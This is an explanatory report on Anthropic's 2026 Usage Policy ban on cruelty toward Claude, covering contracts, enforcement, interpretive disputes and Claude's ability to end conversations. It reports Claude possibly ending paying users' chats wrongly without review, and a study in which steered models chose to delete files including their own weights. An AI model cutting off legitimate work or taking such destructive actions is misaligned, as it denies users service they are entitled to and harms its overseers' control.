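# Paying customers' rights under Anthropic's ban on cruelty toward Claude

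## The rule and the contracts it belongs to

Claude is a family of AI models that Anthropic, a company in San Francisco, develops and sells. Most people know it as a chatbot that answers questions they type into a website or an app. Programmers use it through Claude Code, a tool that writes and changes software, and other companies build Claude into their own products. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's rules for all these users have banned cruelty toward Claude. A paying customer who breaks that rule could, in theory, lose their account. Their options then depend largely on which contract they have with Anthropic and where they live.

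Individuals can use the Free plan or subscribe to Pro or Max. Organizations buy Team or Enterprise plans for their staff. Developers who want Claude inside their own software use the API, which lets that software send requests to Claude, and pay by usage. Some businesses get Claude from a cloud provider or a reseller instead of from Anthropic. End users use Claude through another company's product and have no contract with Anthropic for that use.

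### The announcement and the rule

Anthropic revises its Usage Policy, also called the Acceptable Use Policy, about once a year. The policy lists forbidden uses and special requirements. Anthropic introduced a new version on 8 October in a post titled *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. The company had seen new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. It also wanted clearer requirements for uses in health and finance, and controls for when Claude takes physical actions on its own. Abusive behavior toward the models came last in that list. The new text took effect on 12 November, five weeks later. It replaced a version from September 2025 and is the fifth in the policy's history, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

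The anti-cruelty rule is one line in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which is 17 pages long as a PDF. It forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The policy doesn't define "sustained", "needless" or "cruel", so the guidance on their meaning comes from Anthropic's October announcement, which limited the rule to extreme cases and excluded ordinary frustration. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reported these limits the next day.

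The anti-cruelty rule is one of Anthropic's Universal Usage Standards, which open the policy and apply to every user and every kind of use. These prohibitions are divided into fifteen sections, and the rule is the last of nine items in the section headed "Do Not Engage in Cruel, Abusive, or Psychologically Harmful Conduct". Two later parts of the policy add requirements for particular uses, such as medical advice or chatbots that serve the public.

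The other eight items are almost all about harm to people. They cover the promotion of suicide and eating disorders, body-shaming content, nonconsensual intimate images, bullying, organized harassment, and deceptive products meant to cause emotional harm. One item mentions animal cruelty, but it concerns content that promotes, trivializes or glorifies that cruelty, gore or sexual violence. The anti-cruelty rule is the only item in the section about the mistreatment of Anthropic's own product.

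Anthropic could easily have put the rule against cruelty toward Claude in a later section, "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", which covers wrongs against the company and its service, such as tricking the model into producing harmful outputs, avoiding payment, reselling access, and opening a second account after a ban. By putting the rule next to bullying and harassment, Anthropic treats Claude more as a possible victim than as equipment. The placement doesn't affect the penalties, which are the same for every rule in the policy.

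Anthropic's reason for the rule is uncertainty about Claude's moral status, meaning whether Claude's treatment matters for Claude's own sake. When it first let some Claude models end abusive conversations, in August 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was "highly uncertain" about their moral status and was looking for low-cost precautions in case their treatment does matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* attributes the same uncertainty to the company in describing the new rule. The policy itself gives no reason for the rule and never mentions model welfare.

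### Who has to follow it, and the penalties

The policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services, and Anthropic calls all of these people "users". It names four groups:

- individuals who use its apps, such as Claude.ai and Claude Code
- developers and businesses that use its API and developer platforms
- customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorized resellers
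- end users of products or services that have Claude inside them

The last group can include people who may never have heard of Anthropic. Suppose an airline runs its customer-service assistant on Claude, and a traveller abuses it. The traveller is a "user" under this definition. The airline has to disclose that the assistant is an AI, but Anthropic does not require it to reveal which one. A policy on a website probably cannot bind the traveller directly. In practice, Anthropic can act against the airline by cutting off its access.

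Anthropic may agree to different use restrictions with certain government customers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately address the potential harms. It offers no such option to subscribers or ordinary businesses, apart from programs for cybersecurity and life-science work that are unrelated to the cruelty ban.

The penalties come from a single sentence near the top of the policy, and that sentence covers everything from weapons to spam. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may do any of the following:

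- warn the user
- throttle the user's access, which in ordinary technical usage means slowing it down
- limit access
- suspend access, a temporary loss
- terminate access, a permanent one

Anthropic does not rank these measures, match them to particular offences, or promise a warning before the harsher ones. Under the policy, a first violation of the anti-cruelty rule could therefore end in termination, though the customer's contract and the law may limit this.

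The sentence changed in November, and Rijo treats the change as important to every customer, whatever they use Claude for. Under the September 2025 version, Anthropic could act "if we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy". Now it can act "if we suspect that you may have violated" it, which is a much lower standard. A customer who argues that no violation took place has a weaker case when the company has claimed only a suspicion. The same revision added the two mildest measures, the warning and the limit, so Anthropic also has more ways to respond without closing an account.

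Two smaller provisions matter to someone who runs into the rule. Anthropic's products have automatic safeguards that can stop an output in real time, and the company writes in the policy that meeting such a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". It does not explain whether this covers a conversation that Claude has closed. The policy also prohibits getting around a ban through another account and giving a banned person access. A subscriber who loses an account to a ban and opens a new one therefore breaks a second rule, which is far easier to prove than cruelty.

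### How the policy becomes part of each contract

The policy binds paying customers because their contract incorporates it. Anthropic has two main contracts. The Consumer Terms cover individuals on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and the Commercial Terms cover the API and the Team and Enterprise plans. Claude Code has no separate contract, so a programmer who uses it on a personal Pro subscription is under the Consumer Terms but moves to the Commercial Terms when using it through an employer's API account.

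Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect from 8 October 2025, are a contract between the user and Anthropic, PBC, the American parent company. They "include our Acceptable Use Policy", so anyone who accepts the terms also accepts the policy.

Customers in Europe contract with a different company, Anthropic Ireland, Limited. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* states this explicitly for people in the United Kingdom, whose agreement is now with the Irish subsidiary instead of Anthropic, PBC. The Irish company's consumer contract has at least two versions, both with the same effective date as the American one. In Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for what is probably the European Union, the terms and the Usage Policy together "set out the agreement". The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) that are probably for Britain have almost the same opening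 but also cover an API key "when used by individuals". So a hobbyist who pays for the API may have a consumer contract in one country and a commercial one in another.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, organizations that reside in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom contract with Anthropic Ireland. All others contract with Anthropic, PBC.

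| Plan | Where the customer lives | Contract | Contracting company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro, Max | United States | Consumer Terms | Anthropic, PBC |
| Free, Pro, Max | United Kingdom | Consumer Terms, UK version | Anthropic Ireland, Limited |
| Free, Pro, Max | European Union | Consumer Terms, probably a separate EU version | Anthropic Ireland, Limited |
| API, Team, Enterprise | EEA, Switzerland, United Kingdom | Commercial Terms | Anthropic Ireland, Limited |
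| API, Team, Enterprise | Everywhere else | Commercial Terms | Anthropic, PBC |

Anthropic's terms for schools allow "Customer and its Users" to use the service only in compliance with the Usage Policy, which the terms incorporate by reference, meaning that the policy's text counts as part of the contract. The terms on which US government bodies buy Claude through the reseller Carahsoft have the same clause. This wording makes an organization answerable for its users, so a school is in breach if a pupil breaks the policy. Ordinary business customers should expect something similar, since Anthropic describes the Usage Policy as the rules for what anyone can and can't do with Claude, and offers to email customers when either the policy or the Commercial Terms change.

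The contracts incorporate the policy by reference, so Anthropic can add a rule to the policy without rewriting the contracts. Someone who took out a Pro subscription in the spring of 2026 agreed to a contract with no anti-cruelty rule, but the policy had one by mid-November. Consumer law and the contract's own clause on changes determine whether a company may change an existing contract this way and whether five weeks is enough notice.

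### Enforcement so far

The press picked the rule out of a long and mostly technical update, and the early coverage disagreed about what it could cost a user. The Decoder, a technology news site, ran a headline to the effect that being mean to Claude could now get an account suspended. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, wrote on the contrary that the wording did not explicitly mention banning anyone. The Decoder was closer to the text. The line about cruelty has no penalty attached, but the general sentence on penalties includes both suspension and termination, and it applies to this line as to all the others. (One later article with a promising title is no help here: Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, writes about AI shopping agents and does not discuss this rule.)

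Anthropic's enforcement plans differ from what it is allowed to do, though. It wrote in the announcement that "Claude's ability to end these interactions will remain the primary enforcement mechanism". Wojcik (2026) quotes this sentence in *Calling Claude a clanker probably won't cost you your account* to counter the more alarming headlines. The news agency AFP reported the same statement in a story published in Brazil as C-Level's *Anthropic proíbe comportamento 'cruel' de usuários contra sua IA Claude* (2026). Sood describes a reply on X in which a member of ClaudeDevs repeated the point. A user whose chat Claude ends keeps the account and can start a new chat at once, so the likely penalty for most people is small.

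The word "primary" leaves room for other measures, and Wojcik notes that Anthropic has not ruled out suspensions. He also points out that the announcement mentions Claude ending conversations only in Claude.ai and Claude Code, with no equivalent for the API. On his reading, that leaves API customers with only the general sentence about warnings, limits, suspension and termination. If he is right, the mildest remedy is unavailable for business customers, who may have the most people depending on one account.

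In a quick web search on 28 November 2026, Wojcik found no published report of anyone losing an account under the rule. This is weak evidence, because the rule was only sixteen days old and people banned for tormenting a chatbot may not want to tell a reporter. Anthropic has also not clarified what counts as abuse. The technology site Gizmodo asked, but had received no answer by the time it published.

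## What the rule forbids and how clear it is

A user breaks the anti-cruelty rule only if their behavior toward Claude is sustained, needless, and either abusive or cruel. The rule therefore doesn't cover a single vicious message or a long, unpleasant session that serves some need. Anthropic doesn't define any of these four terms, although it defines others in the same policy. For example, it defines a minor as anyone under 18, regardless of local law, and explains who counts as a "qualified person" to check medical or legal advice from Claude.

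The October announcement, as CBS News quoted it, describes users who "repeatedly act cruelly toward our models, with no discernible purpose". "Repeatedly" clarifies the policy's word "sustained", and "no discernible purpose" clarifies "needless". Nothing in the sentence corresponds to "abusive", so the announced rule is slightly narrower than the policy's.

### The four words

"Sustained" could refer to one long conversation or to a habit that runs across many. Someone who sends thirty insults in ten minutes and someone who sends one every morning for a month are both "repeatedly" abusive. Anthropic gives no number of messages or period of time, but its older guidance on ending conversations offers a rough standard. Claude was to close a chat only as "a last resort when multiple attempts at redirection have failed", according to SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026).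 By that standard, abuse becomes sustained when it continues after Claude has tried several times to change the subject. This inference relies on a different document, but it is reasonable because Anthropic wrote that the new rule "aligns with" the earlier feature.

"Needless" is harder to apply. People who insult a chatbot almost always have a reason, such as letting off steam, amusing their friends or seeing what happens. If those reasons count as needs, the rule covers almost nothing, and if they don't, somebody has to decide which purposes are good enough. A stricter reading would also forbid cruelty that serves a purpose the user could have achieved without it. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 works roughly like this. Courts in England and Wales consider whether a person could reasonably have avoided causing the suffering, and whether it was proportionate to a legitimate purpose.

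The announcement uses the word "discernible", so whether a purpose counts depends on what a reader of the conversation can see. A user who has a good reason but never mentions it in the chat could break the rule.

"Abusive" has several meanings in Anthropic's documents. In the American Consumer Terms, Anthropic tells users not to "abuse, harm, interfere with, or disrupt our Services" and gives examples such as viruses and spam, so abuse there means damage to a computer system. In the section of the policy that contains the anti-cruelty rule, the nearest comparison is the ban on shaming, humiliating, intimidating, bullying or harassing individuals. Abusive behavior toward Claude is probably behavior that would break that ban if Claude were a person, so an insult can be abusive whether or not it hurts anyone.

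"Cruel" usually implies a victim who suffers. In *Anthropic Wants You To Stop Being Mean to Their AI Chatbots*, Verona (2026) approvingly quotes a LinkedIn remark by Barry Scannell, of the Irish law firm William Fry, that "you can't be cruel to numbers and maths". If Scannell is right, nobody can break this part of the rule. Anthropic is unsure whether Claude can suffer.

The word makes more sense as a description of what the user is trying to do and how they go about it. Hawking (2026) took a similar view in *'Torturing' LLMs Is Not Real*, six days before the announcement, arguing that models feel no pain because they aren't conscious, but that people who torment them are probably bad people anyway. This reading also makes a contract easier to apply, because Anthropic can read what a user typed, while nobody can yet check what Claude felt, if it felt anything.

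The rule is also limited to behavior "toward our models". In late September, a project called the AI Torture Chamber drew wide anger for pushing language models into states that resemble pain. According to SmarterArticles, it used only models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are publicly available, including several from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic's rule would not have applied to it. The rule also doesn't cover a story about a suffering robot, because the story isn't behavior toward Claude.

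Anthropic decides what all these words mean, at least at first. Its Safeguards Team monitors use of the products, and Claude also makes a judgment when it closes a chat. The policy doesn't provide for an outside review before a penalty. An American subscriber could eventually ask a court in San Francisco to decide, but few people would sue over a monthly subscription. Four days after the announcement, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) pointed out that the policy left open how the company would judge borderline interactions.

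### The exceptions and where Anthropic put them

The announcement excludes four kinds of behavior from the rule:

- ordinary frustration
- pushback, such as arguing with Claude or rejecting its answers
- dark creative themes
- model testing and research

Early readers took these exceptions at face value. Goa (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that a user may still swear at Claude for breaking their software or write a torture scene. SmarterArticles agreed and said red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) is also allowed.

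The exact wording is a bit less generous. It excludes "common versions of user frustration" and three other items from the ban, and "common versions of" may apply to frustration alone or to all four. If it applies to all four, an unusual experiment or an unusually dark story has less protection than a conventional one.

None of these exceptions appears in the Usage Policy itself, which is a bigger problem for customers. Other sections of that policy do include exceptions. The section on computer systems allows security research with the owner's authorization, the ban on impersonation allows "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", and the surveillance section allows journalism, content moderation, and tracking that people have agreed to. The section on cruelty contains no such exceptions, so a lawyer for Anthropic could argue that the company left them out on purpose.

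The customer's lawyer would argue that the word "needless" already makes exceptions for fiction, research and frustration. That argument works well for the novelist and the researcher, who both need the dark material for their work. It works less well for the frustrated user, since nobody needs to swear at a chatbot. The word "sustained" is that user's main protection.

Where the exceptions appear may matter because the American Consumer Terms limit the "entire agreement" to the terms themselves and any others they expressly incorporate by reference. Companies use clauses like this to stop either side from relying on promises made elsewhere, such as in an advertisement. The terms incorporate the Usage Policy by name but do not mention the announcement. Anthropic could therefore ban a subscriber for something the announcement allows and argue that the announcement was never part of the contract.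 It could also drop an exception without revising the policy.

The subscriber would still have a decent argument, because the announcement can help to explain the contract even if it isn't part of it. California law governs the American terms, and California courts can use outside evidence to interpret a complete written contract if the words can reasonably have the proposed meaning. "Needless" can easily mean "with no discernible purpose", and the evidence would be Anthropic's own explanation, published the day it released the rule. Under the state's Civil Code, courts also resolve any remaining uncertainty against the party that caused it, which would be Anthropic.

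A subscriber could also argue that the announcement is a guideline under the terms, which require users to follow "any guidelines or supplemental terms we may post on the Services" and define the services to include associated websites. If a court agreed, the exceptions might override the main terms, because supplemental terms prevail in a conflict. The argument seems unlikely to succeed. Anthropic published the post as company news and describes it as a summary of the changes, and the clause seems designed to give users extra duties, not extra rights.

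A subscriber could also argue that they wrote a violent novel with Claude in reliance on Anthropic's announcement that dark fiction was fine. Courts usually require a clear promise for this argument, and a statement about what a rule is "meant" to cover is a fairly weak one. Customers in the European Union and the United Kingdom have a further argument, because the law there requires companies to write consumer terms plainly.

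A subscriber who successfully argues that an exception applies may get a refund but might still lose the account. The American terms also forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to harm, including reputational harm, and they let the company end a subscription for reasons unrelated to any violation.

### Six conversations

The conversations in this table are invented. The verdicts apply the policy's wording together with the announcement's exceptions.

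| Conversation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A programmer's build (the step that turns code into a working program) fails for the fifth time. They swear at Claude and carry on. | Clearly allowed |
| A user opens Claude every evening for a month, tells it that it is worthless and deserves to suffer, and asks for nothing. | Clearly forbidden |
| A novelist asks Claude for a scene in which a jailer tortures a prisoner. | Clearly allowed |
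| A user directs the jailer's lines at Claude for a whole afternoon, with no story. | Clearly forbidden |
| An independent researcher threatens and berates Claude in hundreds of chats to see whether its answers get worse. | Uncertain |
| An accountant uses Claude for real work all year and insults it in nearly every message. | Uncertain |

The programmer is the easiest case because the outburst is brief and is the sort of frustration that Anthropic excluded from the ban. Such outbursts are also very common. Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, covered a report that a third of chatbot users in the United States have sworn at or insulted one. A rule against this would put many paying customers in breach.

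The month of insults meets every part of the test, even if the user says it helps them relax. If that were enough, nearly any cruelty would have a purpose. But the verdict depends on how bad the insults are. Typing "you're useless" once a day and logging off would arguably be abusive in the policy's sense, but it would be odd to call that one of the "extreme cases" in the announcement.

The anti-cruelty rule shouldn't worry the novelist much, but other parts of the policy could. The same section bans content that promotes, trivializes or glorifies graphic violence, and another section bans sexually explicit content. Neither ban has a written exception for fiction, and the announcement's exception for dark themes applies only to the anti-cruelty rule. A scene can depict torture without glorifying it, though, so most serious novels should be fine.

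When the user aims the same lines at Claude, they no longer serve a creative purpose, and an afternoon is long enough to count as sustained. A single message probably wouldn't count. A violation is hard to prove because the transcript might look just like improvised role-play, with the user as the jailer and Claude as the prisoner. One line at the top about writing a play could make the whole afternoon look permissible, and Anthropic has only the text to judge whether the user ever meant to write one.

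The announcement exempts testing and research from the ban, and it doesn't require the researcher to have a university post or a company's backing. But the purpose has to be discernible. Telling Claude about the experiment would make the purpose plain, but it could also change Claude's answers and spoil the result. Hundreds of hostile chats from one account would look sustained to anyone who didn't know the reason. The researcher might also break Anthropic's separate rule against jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards) without prior authorization. A stress test that consists only of insults and threats may not break that rule, but one that tries to make Claude produce harmful material would.

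Recent work on other models shows how hard it can be to tell research from torment. SmarterArticles describes one paper, *The Pain Axis*, in which Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg looked for an internal representation of pain in 25 publicly available models. They found a pattern of activity that responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. When they strengthened it, the models wrote about worthlessness and failure, and chose to delete files, including their own weights, far more often than before. Strengthening a similar pattern for fear did not have this effect. The AI Torture Chamber used the paper's method but strengthened the pain pattern further.

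Hawking wrote about a website called the Research Chamber, which puts models through scenarios such as choosing whether to press a button that stops their pain but deletes their last saved version. Hawking thought the results were just bad torture fiction run through a statistical model. If someone tried similar scenarios on Claude and presented them as research, a skeptical reviewer could still see a cruel game. A researcher can reduce that risk by writing down the question and method before starting, or by asking Anthropic first.

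The accountant's case depends on whether the conversation or the insults must have a purpose. The conversation has one, since the accounts get done, but the insults don't contribute to it. The announcement refers to users who *act cruelly* with no discernible purpose, which suggests that the insults need their own justification. Some users believe that threats make a chatbot try harder, and that would be a purpose of sorts. Anthropic probably wouldn't act against this customer, given its promise to limit the rule to extreme cases. But people who use Claude for work all day have the most opportunities to be rude to it and the most to lose if their accounts are closed, so the unclear wording matters more to them than to casual users.

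### Whether a seller may forbid cruelty to its own product

Many of the rule's critics think there is nobody to protect. William Hughes mocked the rule in The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*. Goa reports that Pope Leo XIV and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, have both publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. These objections, like Scannell's remark about numbers and maths, concern AI welfare rather than contracts. But a paying customer could build on them to argue that if Claude is only software, insulting it harms no one, and Anthropic has no more business forbidding it than a carmaker has forbidding drivers to shout at their cars.

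A subscriber doesn't own Claude, which weakens this argument. The American Consumer Terms give the customer rights to access and use the services, but no other "right, title, or interest" in them. A subscriber is closer to a hotel guest than to the owner of a car. The dashboard comparison does fit someone who downloads a publicly available model and runs it on their own computer, but Anthropic's rule doesn't apply to that person.

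Gyms, airlines and online games throw out paying customers who abuse the staff or each other, and this is the most obvious defense of Anthropic's ban. But those rules protect people, who can be hurt and who may stop coming. A private chat with Claude involves no staff or other customers, so the comparison works only if Claude itself can be wronged, which Hughes and Scannell deny.

Anthropic says Claude might be conscious. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the company's models, gave a 15 to 20 percent probability that it was conscious, and that the researcher Kyle Fish estimated 15 percent in 2025. The model's figure is poor evidence, because Claude learned to discuss consciousness from human writing and from Anthropic's training. Even so, someone who took a 15 percent chance seriously could reasonably want to forbid pointless cruelty, since the ban burdens people so little.

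SmarterArticles suggests that the ban also benefits the user, who may be rehearsing bad habits, and everyone else, including people the user talks to later and future models that learn from how people treated earlier ones. These reasons don't require Claude to feel anything, but they are more speculative, and plenty of adults would resent a software company trying to improve their character.

The ban may also have a commercial motive. Alex Blake's TechRadar article *Anthropic bans ‘needless abusive or cruel behavior’ towards Claude* mentions a theory that the company wants better training data. Under the Consumer Terms, Anthropic can train its models on conversations unless the user opts out, so less abuse could mean cleaner data. But even after an opt-out, the terms allow Anthropic to train on conversations flagged for safety review, to get better at detecting harmful content and enforcing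 its policies. Some of the worst abuse may therefore go into training anyway.

Anthropic's ban on erotic chats and sexual fantasies is a better comparison than the gym or the airline, because it doesn't depend on there being a victim. It applies even when the only participants are one adult and Claude. Anthropic has decided what it will sell, as a hotel does when it forbids smoking in a single guest's room. Within the limits of consumer and discrimination law, a seller can restrict its service for reasons of reputation, taste or conscience. So Anthropic can probably forbid cruelty to Claude even if Claude feels nothing. It is less clear whether Anthropic may keep the money of a customer who breaks the rule.

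The complaint about vagueness is stronger. If users can't tell how Anthropic will judge a borderline conversation, as IBTimes UK suggested, careful users will avoid anything close to one. A horror writer might tone down a scene, and a researcher might test a competitor's model instead. Someone who enjoys tormenting a chatbot is less likely to be deterred. The rule could then discourage legitimate uses that Anthropic wanted to allow.

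Anthropic says it intends the rule only for extreme cases, and SmarterArticles calls the rule "narrow, almost apologetic". That should reassure most people in practice, though stating the limit in the contract would reassure them more.

Anthropic has good reason not to define "sustained" with a number. Broad language in law is usually defended on the grounds that people find ways around precise rules, and if Anthropic set the limit at twenty insults, a determined user would stop at nineteen and start again the next day. But that risk doesn't justify leaving the exceptions out of the policy. In the surveillance section, Anthropic lists its exceptions and adds that they apply only if nobody uses them for the purposes that section bans. Similar wording here would protect novelists and researchers without helping a user who falsely describes abuse as a play.

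## When Claude ends a paying user's conversation

The most likely penalty under the anti-cruelty rule is that Claude ends the conversation. The account stays open, but the subscriber can lose some work and may never learn exactly why the chat ended.

### How the feature works

Claude's ability to end conversations predates the ban on cruelty by more than a year. Anthropic gave it to Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 in its consumer chat apps on 15 August 2025, according to the company's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025). Only paying customers could use those models in the apps at the time, so they were the first users whose chats Claude could end.

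The idea came partly from tests that Anthropic ran before releasing Opus 4. In simulated conversations, the model tended to end harmful exchanges when it could. It also showed what Anthropic called "apparent distress" when real users asked for harmful content. The requests in these tests included sexual material about minors and information that could help terrorists. The model mostly behaved this way when users persisted after it had refused several times and tried to change the subject.

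Anthropic built the feature around that pattern. It doesn't describe a fixed procedure, but its conditions amount to roughly this:

1. A user abuses Claude or asks for something harmful, and Claude refuses or tries to steer the conversation somewhere useful.
2. The user carries on, and Claude tries again. Anthropic requires "multiple attempts" but gives no number.
3. Claude concludes that there is no hope left of a productive conversation.
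4. Claude considers whether the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. If so, Anthropic directs it to keep the chat open.
5. Otherwise Claude may use its "end conversation tool", a command that makes the app lock the chat.

Claude has to judge whether these conditions hold, and it can be wrong. The fourth is especially hard to judge, because a person in a crisis may also be abusive, and Claude has only their messages to go on. Anthropic evidently would rather Claude put up with some abuse than leave such a person alone.

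Claude can also end a chat at the user's request. In Anthropic's example screenshot of such a request, Claude warns that this will permanently close the conversation and asks the user to confirm. Anthropic doesn't say whether an abusive user gets the same warning.

Claude can end a chat over harmful requests as well as abuse, so an ended chat isn't proof that the user was cruel to Claude. The October announcement exempts model testing from the anti-cruelty rule, but the 2025 conditions for ending a chat contain no such exemption. A researcher who berates Claude as part of a legitimate experiment could therefore lose the chat without having broken the rule.

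### Which models and products have it

The October announcement, as quoted by SmarterArticles, places the feature on Claude.ai and Claude Code and refers to "Claude models" in general. So the feature has apparently spread beyond the original two models, but the quoted sentence doesn't list the ones that have it. It is also unclear whether the feature applies to Team and Enterprise customers, whose staff use Claude.ai too, because the 2025 post mentioned only "consumer chat interfaces".

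Wojcik noticed that the sentence doesn't mention the API, and there is a plausible technical reason. On Claude.ai, Anthropic stores the conversation and can lock it. With the standard API, the developer's software usually stores the conversation and sends the whole history to Claude with every new request. If Claude tried to end the exchange, the software could send the history again, perhaps with the insults removed. A developer can build a similar tool for Claude, but the developer then decides what happens when Claude uses it.

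### A subscriber in the middle of a project

Suppose a Pro subscriber has spent three weeks on a grant application in a single chat of two hundred messages, and Claude keeps breaking the budget table. The subscriber loses their temper and spends an hour telling Claude that it is worthless and deserves to suffer, ignoring every suggestion to return to the budget, and Claude ends the conversation.

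The subscriber can't add messages to the end of that thread. Anthropic's screenshot shows the earlier messages above the notice, so the subscriber can probably still read and copy their drafts. They can also open a new chat immediately, but it won't contain the two hundred messages, so they will have to paste or upload whatever Claude needs. Claude's optional memory can carry some context between chats, as EconoTimes notes, but it is unlikely to replace three weeks of detailed work.

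A better option is to edit an earlier message. Anthropic kept this possible because users might otherwise lose "important long-running conversations". The subscriber goes back to the last message before the quarrel, changes it and sends it again. This creates a new branch of the conversation, which should contain everything up to that point and none of the abuse. The subscriber loses only the last hour, including any useful work mixed in with the insults.

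So the user loses much less than Claude's warning in the screenshot suggests. Someone who takes "permanently" literally may start over when they could have recovered almost the whole thread by editing a message. The Usage Policy forbids evading restrictions, but editing shouldn't count as evasion because Anthropic itself offers the option.

The subscriber probably won't get back the usage they have already consumed, and Anthropic doesn't offer to restore it in its 2025 post. Anthropic caps how much Pro and Max subscribers can use Claude in a given period, and the hour of abuse presumably counted toward the cap. Uploading the documents to a new chat uses up more of it. A subscriber who reaches the cap the evening before a deadline may have to wait for hours, which could easily be the most serious loss.

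A programmer who uses Claude Code normally keeps the files on their own computer, so the files survive the end of the conversation, although a half-finished change may leave the program broken until someone completes it. Anthropic's 2025 instructions about new chats and edited messages were for the chat apps, so they don't show what a programmer sees when Claude ends a Claude Code session.

### Reasons, review and the risk of a ban

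The notice in Anthropic's screenshot reads "Claude has ended this chat", with no reason or rule given. Claude may have explained itself earlier, since it is supposed to have tried several times to redirect the user, but a user in the middle of a long argument might not recognize those attempts as warnings. Anthropic doesn't promise an explanation afterward.

The 2025 post doesn't promise a review of Claude's decision to end a conversation. Claude decides during the conversation, and nothing in the post suggests that a person checks the decision first. Users who find it surprising can react to Claude's message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or press "Give feedback". Anthropic calls the feature an "ongoing experiment" and presumably uses this feedback to improve it, but doesn't say that anyone will reply to the user or reopen the chat.

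The subscriber could also contact customer support. According to Anthropic's help pages, an AI bot called Fin takes inquiries first and passes those that need more investigation to the product support team. The subscriber would therefore have to go through an AI before reaching a human. Anthropic's formal appeals are for people who have lost their accounts, which this subscriber hasn't.

Anthropic doesn't say whether an ended chat counts toward a ban, either in its 2025 post or in the policy's passage on enforcement. Anthropic promises in the post that an ended chat "will not affect other conversations on their account", which protects the user's other chats but doesn't cover how Anthropic will judge the account later. Goa published a diagram of the process with an arrow from the ended conversation to a violation of the Usage Policy. The diagram is Goa's own interpretation, and Anthropic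 hasn't confirmed that arrow.

Anthropic has good reason not to count ended chats automatically as violations, since some users ask Claude to close a chat, perhaps to see the feature work, and researchers may trigger it during tests. But it could sensibly look more closely at an account with a series of ended chats. Someone who starts another cruel conversation every evening after Claude has closed the last one is a clear case of "sustained" abuse, and such a record might be enough for Anthropic to act, since it needs only a suspicion. A cautious subscriber would assume that Anthropic can see ended chats and may take them into account.

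### How often it happens

In October 2026, Goa reported that Anthropic had published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations. Anthropic has said only that the "vast majority" of users will never notice the feature, which may well be true even if Claude ends many chats. For example, if people held 100 million conversations a day and Claude ended one in 100,000, a thousand users a day would lose a chat. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much higher or lower.

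Anthropic publishes figures for account bans, a harsher penalty than ending a conversation. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers all kinds of violations and ends months before the anti-cruelty rule took effect. It also counts accounts rather than conversations, so it can't be used to estimate how often Claude ends a chat.

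There is no known error rate either. To estimate one, people would have to read a sample of ended chats and decide whether Claude had met Anthropic's conditions in each. They would also have to sample abusive chats that stayed open, since Claude can fail to end a chat when it should. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that its writer tried to trigger the feature around its launch, but Claude kept chatting. This suggests that Anthropic had set the threshold fairly high. But it was one informal attempt on models that Anthropic has since replaced, and it can't show how often Claude wrongly cuts off a customer who is working.

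Reviewers would also disagree about some cases, such as a user who insults Claude because they think it improves the answers. EconoTimes explains that the research on this is mixed. Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar gave ChatGPT-4o fifty multiple-choice questions and found that it got 84.8 percent right with the rudest prompts and 80.8 percent with the most polite. Ziqi Yin and colleagues had earlier found that impolite wording often made answers worse. Neither result establishes that rudeness works on Claude, but a user who had read the first study could honestly say they were trying to get better answers. If Claude ended that user's chat, one reviewer might call it a mistake and another might think Claude had put up with enough.

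### Whether a wrongly ended chat is a defect

If Claude closes the grant writer's chat after a single swear word, without trying to redirect them, it has ignored Anthropic's conditions for ending a chat. The grant writer could reasonably say that the service they paid for didn't work properly. Calling the feature an experiment is a weak defense, since they paid for a working product and didn't volunteer to test one.

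But the subscriber would also need to show that Anthropic broke a promise, which is difficult under an American contract. The Consumer Terms give subscribers access to a service, which is much less specific than a right to keep a particular chat open. Anthropic called the feature a "last resort" in a web post, but that post, like the October exceptions, may not be part of the contract. Anthropic could also argue that everyone knows AI models make mistakes, and that a wrongly closed chat is no worse than a wrong answer, for which nobody expects a refund. The subscriber's case is stronger in the European Union and the United Kingdom, which have specific rules on defective digital services.

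Even a subscriber who proved a defect would struggle to prove much of a loss. Courts generally don't compensate people for losses they could reasonably have avoided, and this subscriber could have edited an earlier message and carried on within minutes. A day without Claude is worth about 67 cents on a $20 monthly plan and less than $7 on a $200 one. Filing a small claim in California costs at least $30, more than a month of the cheaper plan, although a subscriber who wins can usually recover the fee.

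A missed deadline could cost far more. If the grant was worth $50,000, the subscriber might want to claim that amount. They would have to show that they would have won the grant, that Anthropic could have foreseen the loss when they signed up, and that the closed chat caused it. The last point is the hardest to prove, because the subscriber could have opened a new chat at once or finished the budget by hand.

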